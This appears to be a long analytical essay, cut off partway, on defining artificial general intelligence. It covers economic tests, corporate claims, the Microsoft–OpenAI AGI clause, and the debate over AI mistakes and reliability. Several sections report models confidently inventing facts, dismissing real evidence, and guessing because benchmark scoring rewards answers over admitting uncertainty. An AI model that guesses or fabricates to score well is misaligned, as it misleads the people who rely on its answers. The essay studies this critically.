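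Somebody who asks whether AGI has arrived and is told "57%" or "Emerging" may feel that the question hasn't been answered. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in 2024 that AGI may have no arrival date. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes him as saying that he no longer thought of it as "like a moment in time". The technology may develop gradually, but we still need a rule for when it counts as AGI, just as the law sets an age of adulthood even though people mature gradually.

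A scale can supply a rule for deciding whether a system is an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues draw the line at 100%, so GPT-5 was not an AGI by their definition. Morris and colleagues say that the Competent level best matches many earlier ideas of AGI, and in their assessment no public system had reached it. The objection is therefore mistaken if it means that a scale can't give a yes-or-no answer. It is stronger against these particular scales, because a verdict near the line would depend on what "most tasks" means, or on whether good average performance can make up for bad days.

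Hendrycks gave a different answer earlier in 2025, when he, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that there is no clear point at which AGI is reached, because abilities arrive at different times. They wanted policy to follow specific dangerous capabilities instead, such as sophisticated cyberattacks, expert virology and AI research without human help.

Their examples also show why one level can't serve every public purpose. An attacker who can try a thousand times needs the AI to succeed only once, so a government worried about cyberattacks should look at the system's best results. A hospital that wants to let the same system update patients' records without supervision should look at how often it fails. A rating based on average performance could mislead both the government and the hospital.

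## The view that AGI should be judged by economic results, or the term dropped

Some people judge AGI by the economic value of its work instead of by levels or scores. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Investors and executives have since announced, based on looser economic tests, that AGI has arrived. Others, including OpenAI's chief executive, have suggested that the term is no longer very useful.

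### How errors enter an economic test

The Charter sets no maximum error rate. Mistakes count under its definition because they make work less valuable, either by doing damage or by requiring the employer to pay somebody to find them first.

Suppose processing an insurance claim is worth $40 to a firm, an uncorrected mistake costs $500, and a check that catches and corrects every mistake costs $15. If a worker gets 1% of claims wrong, unchecked mistakes cost the firm an average of $5 per claim. At 3% they cost $15, as much as the check, so above that error rate the firm saves money by checking every claim.

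Suppose a clerk gets 1% of claims wrong and costs $30 per claim, while a machine gets 10% wrong and costs $1. The firm makes $5 per claim from the clerk and $24 from the machine, even though it has to check all the machine's work. A system that Marcus would consider far too unreliable can therefore score higher than a person on an economic test. But if the checker has to redo the whole claim, so that a check costs $40, the firm loses $1 on every claim it gives the machine and the clerk is more profitable.

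Other words in the Charter are stricter. "Outperform" suggests better work, not just cheaper work, and a system is hardly "highly autonomous" if a person checks everything it does. "Autonomous" probably requires more reliability than "economically valuable" does, though the Charter gives no number for either.

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that he had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. The model did it, but he "had to sit there babysitting it for three hours". A benchmark would count this as a success without including the three hours of supervision, which would matter to an employer.

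Todd frames the economic test as whether an employer would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job. An employer making that choice would take into account the AI's mistakes, the work of checking its output, and its price. In early 2026 Todd thought AI had clearly not reached this standard. He rejected the reply that the models were intelligent enough and only lacked the right software around them. Some of the gaps seemed to him to be gaps in skill, and even if only the software was missing, he thought AGI would not exist until someone had built it.

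Such a test is hard to apply to "most" work. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) calls the Charter's definition "not assessable" because an examiner would need an ever-growing set of tasks.

Halperin avoids this problem by looking at interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so if investors believed that AI was about to speed up growth, real interest rates (those left after subtracting inflation) should rise. His rule of thumb is that real rates rise by one percentage point for each extra point of growth. If growth reached the 10% that some AI executives talk about, real rates would be near 10% too. In September 2026 they were far below that, although they had risen by three or four points since 2021. Halperin attributed only part of that rise to spending on AI. He also cited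 the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields tended to fall slightly around major model releases.

AI companies can't easily influence this measure, which is a strong point in its favour. But it measures investors' expectations, which may be wrong. It would also miss an AGI that firms were slow to adopt.

### Sequoia and the ability to figure things out

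Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, used a much easier test. In *2026*, an essay published in January of that year, the firm declared that "AGI is here, now" and defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out". It called this a functional definition and said it had no authority to offer a technical one. According to the essay, a person or machine needs three things to figure things out: some basic knowledge, the ability to reason from it, and the ability to keep trying until an answer emerges. Sequoia thought that AI had acquired the third only in the preceding few weeks, with coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

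In its main example, a company founder asks an agent to find someone to manage relations with software developers. The agent starts with job titles, which prove uninformative, and switches to videos of conference talks. It compares the speakers' followings on social media and looks for people who have been posting less, since this may mean they are losing interest in their jobs. After 31 minutes it has chosen one candidate and drafted an email to her. The example doesn't show whether she wanted the job or had been posting less for another reason, such as a holiday, which is an odd omission for a definition based on results.

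Sequoia admitted that agents hallucinate, lose track of what they are doing and sometimes go confidently in the wrong direction. It estimated that they could "probably work reliably for ~30 minutes". Citing a trend in which the length of task that AI can complete doubles about every seven months, it expected them to manage a full day's work by 2028. The arithmetic is right, since half an hour becomes eight hours after four doublings, or 28 months. But Sequoia did not say what success rate it counted as reliable. It also proposed being able to hire an agent as a test of AGI, though few people would keep a job if they were reliable for only half an hour at a time.

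Lewis Liu, an AI scientist and investor, replied the same week in *Greenland and the limits of Artificial General Intelligence*. He welcomed Sequoia's definition as a challenge to people who build AI products but thought it dangerous to call those products AGI. Liu had asked several models, including ChatGPT 5.2 on its most thorough setting, about the crisis over Greenland that was then dividing the United States from its allies. He showed them a screenshot of the Wikipedia page on the crisis, and every model called it a fabrication. When he cited real news reports, ChatGPT advised him to relax and insisted that "this is not a real crisis".

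This is one user's experience, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. It is still a good counterexample because it concerns the ability Sequoia chose to define AGI. A person back from a year at sea might also have doubted the story at first, but a few newspapers would have convinced them. The models had the evidence but relied on outdated information instead, which is the weakness Geudens wants a definition of AGI to rule out.

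Liu also complained that models tend to share the political outlook of the companies that make them, so an agent doesn't start its research from a neutral position. His other complaint was that models vary their answers where they shouldn't. Someone ordering a shirt online, for example, has a fixed size but can choose any pattern, and Liu thinks models constantly confuse the two kinds of decision. He proposed narrower uses, better information about the user's situation, and automatic checks that call in a person. These remedies are sensible for systems that nobody can fully trust. He also suggested calling existing systems "Artificial Narrow Intelligence", but that name seems wrong for systems that will attempt almost anything.

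### Huang's billion-dollar company

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, so he profits from confidence in AI. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how far away AGI was. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman proposed counting an AI as AGI if it could start, grow and run a successful technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI."

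His explanation made the test much easier to pass. "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever," he told Fridman. He said an agent might create a simple app that a few billion people paid 50 cents to use, and then go out of business. Many early internet companies rose and fell that way, he said, with websites no more sophisticated than those an agent could build now. But he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

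The two answers are consistent if an AGI needs to succeed only occasionally. If each of 100,000 agents has a one in 50,000 chance of creating a hit, the chance that at least one does is about 86%, although any particular agent will almost certainly fail. But Fridman had asked for an AI that could run a company, and Huang described one that could create a successful app by luck. An agent couldn't run Nvidia for more than 30 years, as Huang has, without making good decisions most of the time.

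Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, had earlier proposed a test with the same weakness, in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million. Interconnects' *AGI is what you want it to be* (2024) calls this probably the best of the popular tests, because it is ambitious and easy to interpret. A reader objected that a model could pass by finding one trick easy for machines and very hard for people, such as high-speed trading. Requiring the AI to do this in several different businesses would make the test much more informative.

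Gulf News' *‘I think we’ve achieved AGI’* reports that critics of Huang's claim also objected that he had replaced cognitive ability with economic output. Even on economic output, his only evidence was that such a company was possible. Six months later Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a billion-dollar business built by an agent alone, or by one person with a model, was still hypothetical. By then Huang had repeated his claim, this time about Astra, without mentioning the test.

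Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more cautious in the spring of 2026, when he described himself as "70 to 80% there". R&D World quotes him as expecting AGI within a couple of years. He thought it would still be jagged but would have a minimum level of ability at almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, a requirement that Huang's test lacks.

### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

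For nearly seven years, a contract clause gave the arrival of AGI a legal meaning for OpenAI and Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces it from July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". The contract excluded AGI itself. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, so it could end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's best technology by declaring that the company had done so. Interconnects predicted in 2024 that a judge or jury would end up defining AGI.

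By then the companies had privately agreed on a more concrete definition. Under their 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could earn its earliest investors the maximum profits they were entitled to, about $100 billion in all. Willison cites a December 2024 report on the agreement by the news site The Information.

A profit target leaves less room for dispute than "most economically valuable work", but it measures OpenAI's business as much as its models. A chatbot that often made mistakes could meet the target if enough people paid for it, and a flawless system might miss it because competitors sold something similar for very little.

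In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Several rights depended on it:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its cloud service's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to other companies' software, would last until AGI.
- The two companies' revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI.
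- Microsoft's right to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to models and products, however, would run until 2032 whether or not AGI arrived, so a declaration of AGI could no longer end all of its access. The announcement gave the expert panel no criteria for judging whether AGI had been reached. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how the experts were supposed to decide, given that people raise the standard each time a machine meets it. Unless the contract specified how many mistakes an AGI may make, the panel would have had to decide that too, and a great deal of money would have depended on its answer.

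The panel's role did not last long. On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms. It would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would keep its licence until 2032 but lose exclusivity. Willison concluded that the new terms ended the AGI clause.

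Another contract may still refer to AGI. Before Amazon and OpenAI had agreed terms, The Standard's *Amazon’s US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* relayed a report that $35 billion of Amazon's investment could depend on an AGI milestone or a stock market listing. The published terms include the listing and another milestone that the companies blacked out, according to GeekWire's *Filings*. Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," which GeekWire took as a sign that AGI was not the hidden milestone. But a payment that starts when OpenAI reaches AGI would be consistent with his statement.

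### The case for dropping the term

Altman's view of the term changed quickly. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*). In August, when CNBC asked him whether GPT-5 had brought AGI closer, he said AGI was "not a super useful term" because people define it differently (CNBC article reposted by Newsio, 2025).

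That December he went further in a podcast interview, which Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes. He suggested agreeing that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much so far, and moving on to superintelligence. He said a system might count as superintelligent when it could do a better job as US president, head of a major company or director of a very large laboratory than any person could, even one helped by AI. He also said that "we never defined" AGI, although OpenAI's Charter had defined it more than seven years earlier, and AGI had not been reached by that definition.

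The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* finds it ironic that Altman dismissed the term a few months before signing the October 2025 agreement that depended on it. In February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had been just as dismissive of companies declaring for themselves that they had reached an AGI milestone. Altman may still be right about the word, but his inconsistency suggests treating his opinion of it with some caution, since a vague term gives OpenAI more freedom in deciding what it has achieved.

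Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has the more principled objection that human intelligence isn't general, which is why he has long preferred the phrase "human-level AI". He and Goldfeder, with other colleagues, argue that evolution made people good at what they needed for survival, and that we don't notice what we are bad at. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, loses to programs that are not especially hard to write, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Hassabis and Musk replied to this line of argument that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, so in practice people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

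They now consider even human ability too narrow a goal. They propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to outdo people at anything important people do, and can also do useful things people can't. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new tasks, which is more practical than testing it on everything. But "important" is about as vague as "economically valuable", and measuring learning speed doesn't remove the problem of reliability. If one system reaches 90% accuracy in an hour and another reaches 99.9% in a week, which one learned the task faster depends on how accurate it has to be.

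Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared AGI to the Bay Area as the destination of a long drive. The vagueness of the name matters only as the driver gets close. Someone leaving Chicago can head west, but has to know before the end of the trip whether the address is in San Francisco or San Jose.

Helen Toner, a former member of the OpenAI board that would once have decided when AGI had arrived, makes much the same argument in *The term AGI is almost useless*. She calls the concept a "fuzzy cloud" and thinks the term was useful while any sort of general system was still far away. She argues that today's models are inside the cloud, because they meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. Their uneven abilities make this worse, since a system that improved evenly might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

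Toner recommends naming the particular change one has in mind. It might be AI that does all AI research without people, which could make progress much faster, AI that adapts as well as people do, which could put many of them out of work, AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, or AI that is conscious. This is good advice for anyone making a forecast or a policy. It also makes the argument about mistakes easier to settle, though it doesn't end it, because how reliable an AI must be depends on the change. An AI that had to keep its own power stations and chip factories running would need to be highly reliable to survive, but an AI doing research can be wrong most days and still be very productive if its experiments expose the errors.

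### What would be lost

AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, written after the release of o3, argues that a declaration of AGI is "not an actionable event" for businesses, developers, policymakers or safety. That is probably right about the technology, which a declaration doesn't change. But it was wrong about at least one business, because Microsoft could have lost valuable rights if AGI had been declared before the clause in its contract with OpenAI ended. The two companies replaced the clause with dates and a limit on payments, so commercial contracts can evidently be written without the term.

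Public promises are harder to replace. In its Charter, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Whether a rival has come that close depends on the definition of AGI. Legg's recent forecast for minimal AGI does not meet the condition, though it may sound as if it does, because it is not about a specific company and the Charter's definition is much more demanding. If AGI has already been built, the pledge is meaningless, because no rival can be about to build it first.

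*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published for OpenAI, mentions AGI only twice and doesn't repeat the pledge. It says that OpenAI expects to collaborate at times with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. This commitment is much weaker, and outsiders would find it hard to show that OpenAI had broken it.

Measured thresholds are one possible substitute. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass successive levels of capability. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they would set the levels using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other tests. Companies would have less room to argue about a number than about whether a system is an AGI. But perplexity is an average over a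 lot of text, so a model can improve on it and still invent a court case. Such a threshold may be a reasonable trigger for safety rules, but an employer can't use it to decide whether to let the model work unchecked.

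## Whether human mistakes are a fair standard

People who think AGI has arrived often argue that humans make mistakes too, so mistakes can't disqualify a machine. If people have general intelligence despite getting some easy things wrong, a machine could too, but it doesn't follow that a machine could have general intelligence no matter how many mistakes it made.

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told reporters that models probably hallucinate less than people, "but they hallucinate in more surprising ways", according to BusinessGhana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans*. He called this a suspicion and said it depended on how one measured, but he didn't see hallucination as an obstacle to AGI.

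Critics think the problem with AI mistakes is that they are surprising. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that people have spent millennia building defences against one another's errors. Casinos rotate their dealers, who get careless if they do one task for too long, and hospital staff mark a patient's limb before surgery so that the surgeon operates on the right one. Such defences depend on errors following a pattern. In a passage quoted on the technology site Slashdot, Schneier and Sanders say that someone who gets calculus wrong will probably also answer "I don't know" to questions about calculus. An LLM, they say, makes mistakes across subjects without admitting ignorance, and might be as likely to get calculus wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats.

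The pattern of errors can matter more than the error rate. Suppose a clerk and a model each process 1,000 files and get 50 wrong. The clerk flags 100 files as doubtful, and 40 of the errors are among them, so a supervisor who checks those files misses ten errors. The model flags nothing, and its errors are spread randomly among the files. A supervisor who checks 100 of them will find about five errors and miss about 45.

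However, calling models' errors "scattered" now looks too strong. The errors do cluster, though often not where a person would expect. In Google DeepMind's exam of simple questions, they clustered around visual perception.

### Alexander and Marcus on what a failure shows

The best-known argument over this was a series of essays in June 2022 by Gary Marcus and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander's *My Bet* argued that newer models keep solving the examples critics use. Marcus had published a list of easy prompts that OpenAI's GPT-2 got wrong. In one, the model put two trophies on a table, added another and counted five. Alexander gave nine of these prompts to a later version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. He also tried a similar prompt each time, in case OpenAI had patched the published one.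 On six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, he gave the later version 4.5 points. He concluded that if LLMs lacked some essential quality, Marcus's examples hadn't revealed it, because a later model got most of them right. He did not conclude that LLMs had real intelligence.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that the chance of a right answer to any given question had probably risen. But he thought the underlying problem remained, since he and Ernest Davis could still break the new models easily. Davis also pointed out that Alexander had retested only questions the old model got wrong, so he couldn't see whether the new one failed questions the old one had got right.

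Retesting a model only on questions it has failed can make it seem to improve when it hasn't. If a model gets each question right half the time at random, it will get about three right when retested on six it has just failed, without having changed. When Davis reran the full set of questions from 2020, he found a much smaller improvement and some backsliding.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander reported putting Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, against 63% for GPT-3. A five-year-old isn't missing any part of the brain that adults have, so he took her mistakes to show that she was reasoning as adults do, only worse, and suggested that GPT-3 might be doing the same. He gave other examples of people who reason badly without lacking a faculty: dreamers accept absurd events, and many adults judge that a woman called Linda is more likely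 to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible.

Alexander also cites interviews that the psychologist A. R. Luria held with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one of them that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and that Novaya Zemlya always has snow. When Luria asked what colour the bears there were, the peasant replied that he had seen only black bears and didn't talk about what he hadn't seen. This supports Alexander's view that people have to learn abstract reasoning. But the peasant also refused to assert something without evidence, which a model fails to do when it invents a court case. The example therefore counts against the idea that people and models fail alike when it comes to hallucination.

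Marcus replied in a footnote to *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that an AGI ought to do better than people where people are especially weak. He wrote that nobody should be able to announce an AGI just by building a machine that makes arithmetic errors. That is true, but Alexander had said that errors were poor evidence against general intelligence, not that they were evidence for it.

Marcus and Alexander disagreed more about the future. Marcus put the chance that AI would need a paradigm shift at 90%, and Alexander at about 60%. Marcus also offered to bet that he and Davis could find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed.

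### The bet with Vitor

Alexander bet against one of his readers, Vitor, over a flaw in DALL-E 2, the image generator that OpenAI released in 2022. It usually drew the things a user asked for but mixed up how they were related. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought that solving this would take a real internal model of the world, while Alexander expected ordinary progress to be enough.

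They agreed to give five prompts to the best image model available on 1 June 2025. One described a stained-glass scene of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth. The model would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures matched the prompt in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

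Three months later, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had met the terms. Readers objected, a team of professional data labellers accepted only one of the three passes he had claimed, and he agreed to wait. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the later results.

| Date | Model | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
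| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5, by Alexander's own count |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 |

Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. The terms, however, tested capability and hardly tested reliability. A model that draws a scene correctly only 15% of the time has about an 80% chance of getting at least one of ten pictures right. If it does equally well on all five prompts, it has about a 94% chance of winning the bet. GPT-4o did much better than the terms required, getting every scene right on the first try. It still failed a harder prompt that combined a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper headline and the raven with its key.

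Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, conceded the bet but denied that AI had mastered the skill. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on similar pictures. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed all four times. Marcus wrote that such examples will be much harder to find when we really have AGI, and he predicted that they would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

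Later models' results have mostly supported Alexander's view. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* describes a newer model that could fill in the kind of table Marcus had listed as a failure, including a column counting the vowels in each US state's name. The post's author assumed the data still contained a few mistakes, as it would from most human assistants. In 2022 Alexander gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. The best models' high scores on the DeepMind exam suggest that he may well be right about text, though less clearly about pictures.

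Marcus's prediction has another year to run, and leading models still fail some simple questions in the same exam, which gives him some support. Both men could be right, since Alexander's forecast is about how often models fail and Marcus's is about whether a tester can still find failures.

### Which people, and under what conditions

The result of comparing a model with "people" depends heavily on which people are chosen. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 very hard science questions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a results page from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, gives human scores of 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts who could search the web. A model that scored 50% would be 16 points ahead of the non-experts and 15 points behind the experts. Leading models passed the experts' score in 2024.

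The difficulty of the questions matters just as much. An attentive adult should correctly answer nearly all questions that involve counting steaming coffee mugs and almost none of GPQA, whereas a 2026 model is excellent at GPQA and occasionally miscounts the mugs. The model would do better on an average over both kinds of question, but the adult would do better under a rule that an AGI must not fail where ordinary people succeed.

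Help can also change the error rate. Professionals seldom work from memory. A solicitor looks up the case and asks a colleague to read the letter before it goes out. If the solicitor makes a mistake in 5% of letters and the colleague catches four in five of them, only 1% of letters reach clients with a mistake. It would be unfair to compare that 1% with the error rate of a model working alone, or to compare a model that can search the web with a solicitor who can't.

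A second copy of a model is a less useful check than a second solicitor, because it tends to share the first copy's misconceptions, but it can still help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had four leading models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. All four gave fewer wrong answers this way, but also fewer right ones.

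The remaining choice is whether the test allows "I don't know". In 2026, *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reported asking 57 models about 200 bacterial species that the researchers had made up. The instructions allowed the answer "NA" for an unknown species. Of 11,399 responses, 66% were "NA" and 33.6% assigned the made-up species to a category as if it existed. GPT-5-nano assigned a category 0.5% of the time, the lowest rate, and a small Llama model did so 92% of the time, the highest. The full-size GPT-5 did so slightly more often than GPT-5-nano, its smallest version, so a more capable model isn't always more likely to answer "I don't know" when it should.

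None of these figures can confirm Amodei's suspicion, because the researchers measured invention only in models. A microbiologist would presumably look up an unfamiliar name or admit to not knowing it, though a student in an oral exam might well bluff.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the comparison with a student central to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked a DeepSeek model to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. They trace such answers to two stages of training.

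In the first stage, a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even if every sentence in the training data is true. Their proof compares writing a true statement with an easier job, which is sorting statements into valid and invalid. A model that can't do the sorting can't reliably do the writing either. In simplified form, the result is

err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − V/E − δ

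where

- err is the share of the model's output that is wrong;
- err_IIV is how often the model sorts wrongly ("IIV" stands for "is it valid") when half the statements are valid and half are random errors;
- V/E is the number of valid answers to a question divided by the number of wrong ones;
- δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, and this stage of training tends to keep it small.

A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so V/E is about 0.5%. If the model sorts 10% of statements wrongly and δ is 1%, at least 18% of its answers will be wrong.

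Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn. Kalai and colleagues show that for arbitrary facts like these, the error rate after the first stage should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the first 100 birds a birdwatcher records belong to species seen only once, the next bird has about a one in five chance of being a new species. Similarly, if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, a model will be asked about many it has never seen, and it should get at least about 20% wrong. It will rarely be wrong about capital cities, because they appear many times.

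This helps sort out the argument between Alexander and Marcus. Some mistakes come from a poor method, and a better model stops making them. DeepSeek's V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, while the company's reasoning model spelled the word out and got it right. But a system can't work out a stranger's birthday, however intelligent it is, so it has to look it up or decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are unanswerable, but that hallucination isn't inevitable, because a model can abstain.

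Developers use the second stage of training partly to make models more truthful. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring works against this goal. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know, and developers tend to keep whatever scores well.

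Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model gives an answer that has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − L(1 − p). With no penalty, a guess with a 20% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2, so guessing is better than abstaining. With a penalty of 1, the same guess has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so abstaining is better.

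| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 20% confidence | At 60% | At 80% | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 75% |
| 9 | −7.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 90% |

On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, though it got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Anyone choosing by accuracy alone would have picked o4-mini. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless.

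Kalai and colleagues' own experiment suggests that this won't be enough by itself. They told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how they would score the answers. The models abstained more as the stakes rose, but at the equivalent of a penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than answering nothing. The test's scoring can't explain the result, since it favoured abstaining. Either training had left the models inclined to answer, or they misjudged how likely they were to be right. OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked when they wrote the preprint, decides how to score its own training runs, so it needn't wait for public benchmarks to change.

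If this explanation is broadly right, human and machine errors differ partly because people and machines learn under different conditions. People also bluff in exams, but they learn elsewhere not to, because making up facts such as birthdays soon leads to embarrassment.

### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience tests factual recall in law, health, business, software and other fields. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model loses no points for abstaining. When the test came out in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra later scored 44 on the same version of the test.

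In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy. On the new version, Artificial Analysis puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Models scored almost the same on the private questions as on the public ones, so training on the published questions can't explain much of the progress.

The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all its answers. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%. Together with its net score, this implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and declined or only partly answered the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score implies that it got about 22% wrong. So when Gemini 4 Carbon gives a full answer, it is right about 93% of the time, compared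 with about 76% for Fable 5.1.

A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score is no higher than 46, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly. On the older version, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a tiny model that presumably declined to answer nearly every question it didn't know.

No single person could get 59% on a test that covers so many professions. But most people asked about an unfamiliar area of law would say they didn't know, and a model that says it doesn't know no longer makes the kind of mistake that critics find so alien.

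### Which requirements survive the comparison

It is unreasonable to require that an AGI never be wrong, since no person meets that standard, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would count a flawless machine as a superintelligence. Requiring its mistakes to look human isn't much better, because a colleague who made one bizarre mistake a year would be more dependable than one who made an ordinary mistake every week. The strangeness of a mistake matters to whoever designs the checks, but people can learn where a new kind of worker tends to go wrong.

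Marcus's 2022 standard, reliability comparable to that of people, is still usable if it specifies which people and what conditions. The natural choice is a competent adult who is awake, is doing familiar work and has the same help as the machine. That excludes Alexander's dreamers and his five-year-old. It also excludes Marcus's calculator as a benchmark, because competent adults get long sums wrong. By this standard, models already do well on hard questions with definite answers. They are less convincing on simple questions about pictures, where a competent adult who looks carefully makes very few mistakes.

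The strongest case is for requiring a system to recognise when it is likely to be wrong, because ordinary people do this. The philosophy professor in the Daily Nous discussion, for example, can say where their knowledge is limited. People do it imperfectly, so a machine should be allowed to as well, provided that it still attempts a reasonable share of the questions. On factual recall, Gemini 4 Carbon comes closer to meeting this requirement than Claude Fable 5.1, even though it answers fewer questions correctly.

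## How reliability is measured, and how much would be enough

Marcus wants an AGI to be about as reliable as people, and Hassabis wants it to be consistent across the board, but neither has given a figure. A reliability requirement needs a figure to be testable. It also needs a rule for what to count, because the same system can be 80% reliable by one way of counting and 17% reliable by another.

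### Long chains of steps

Small error rates matter most in work with many steps, where one mistake can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, an agent completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time, and raising the rate to 99.9% increases that to 90%. The table shows the highest error rate, in mistakes per 10,000 steps, at which a system could finish jobs of different lengths.

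| Steps in the job | To finish 50% of jobs | To finish 90% | To finish 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 670 | 105 | 10 |
| 100 | 69 | 11 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

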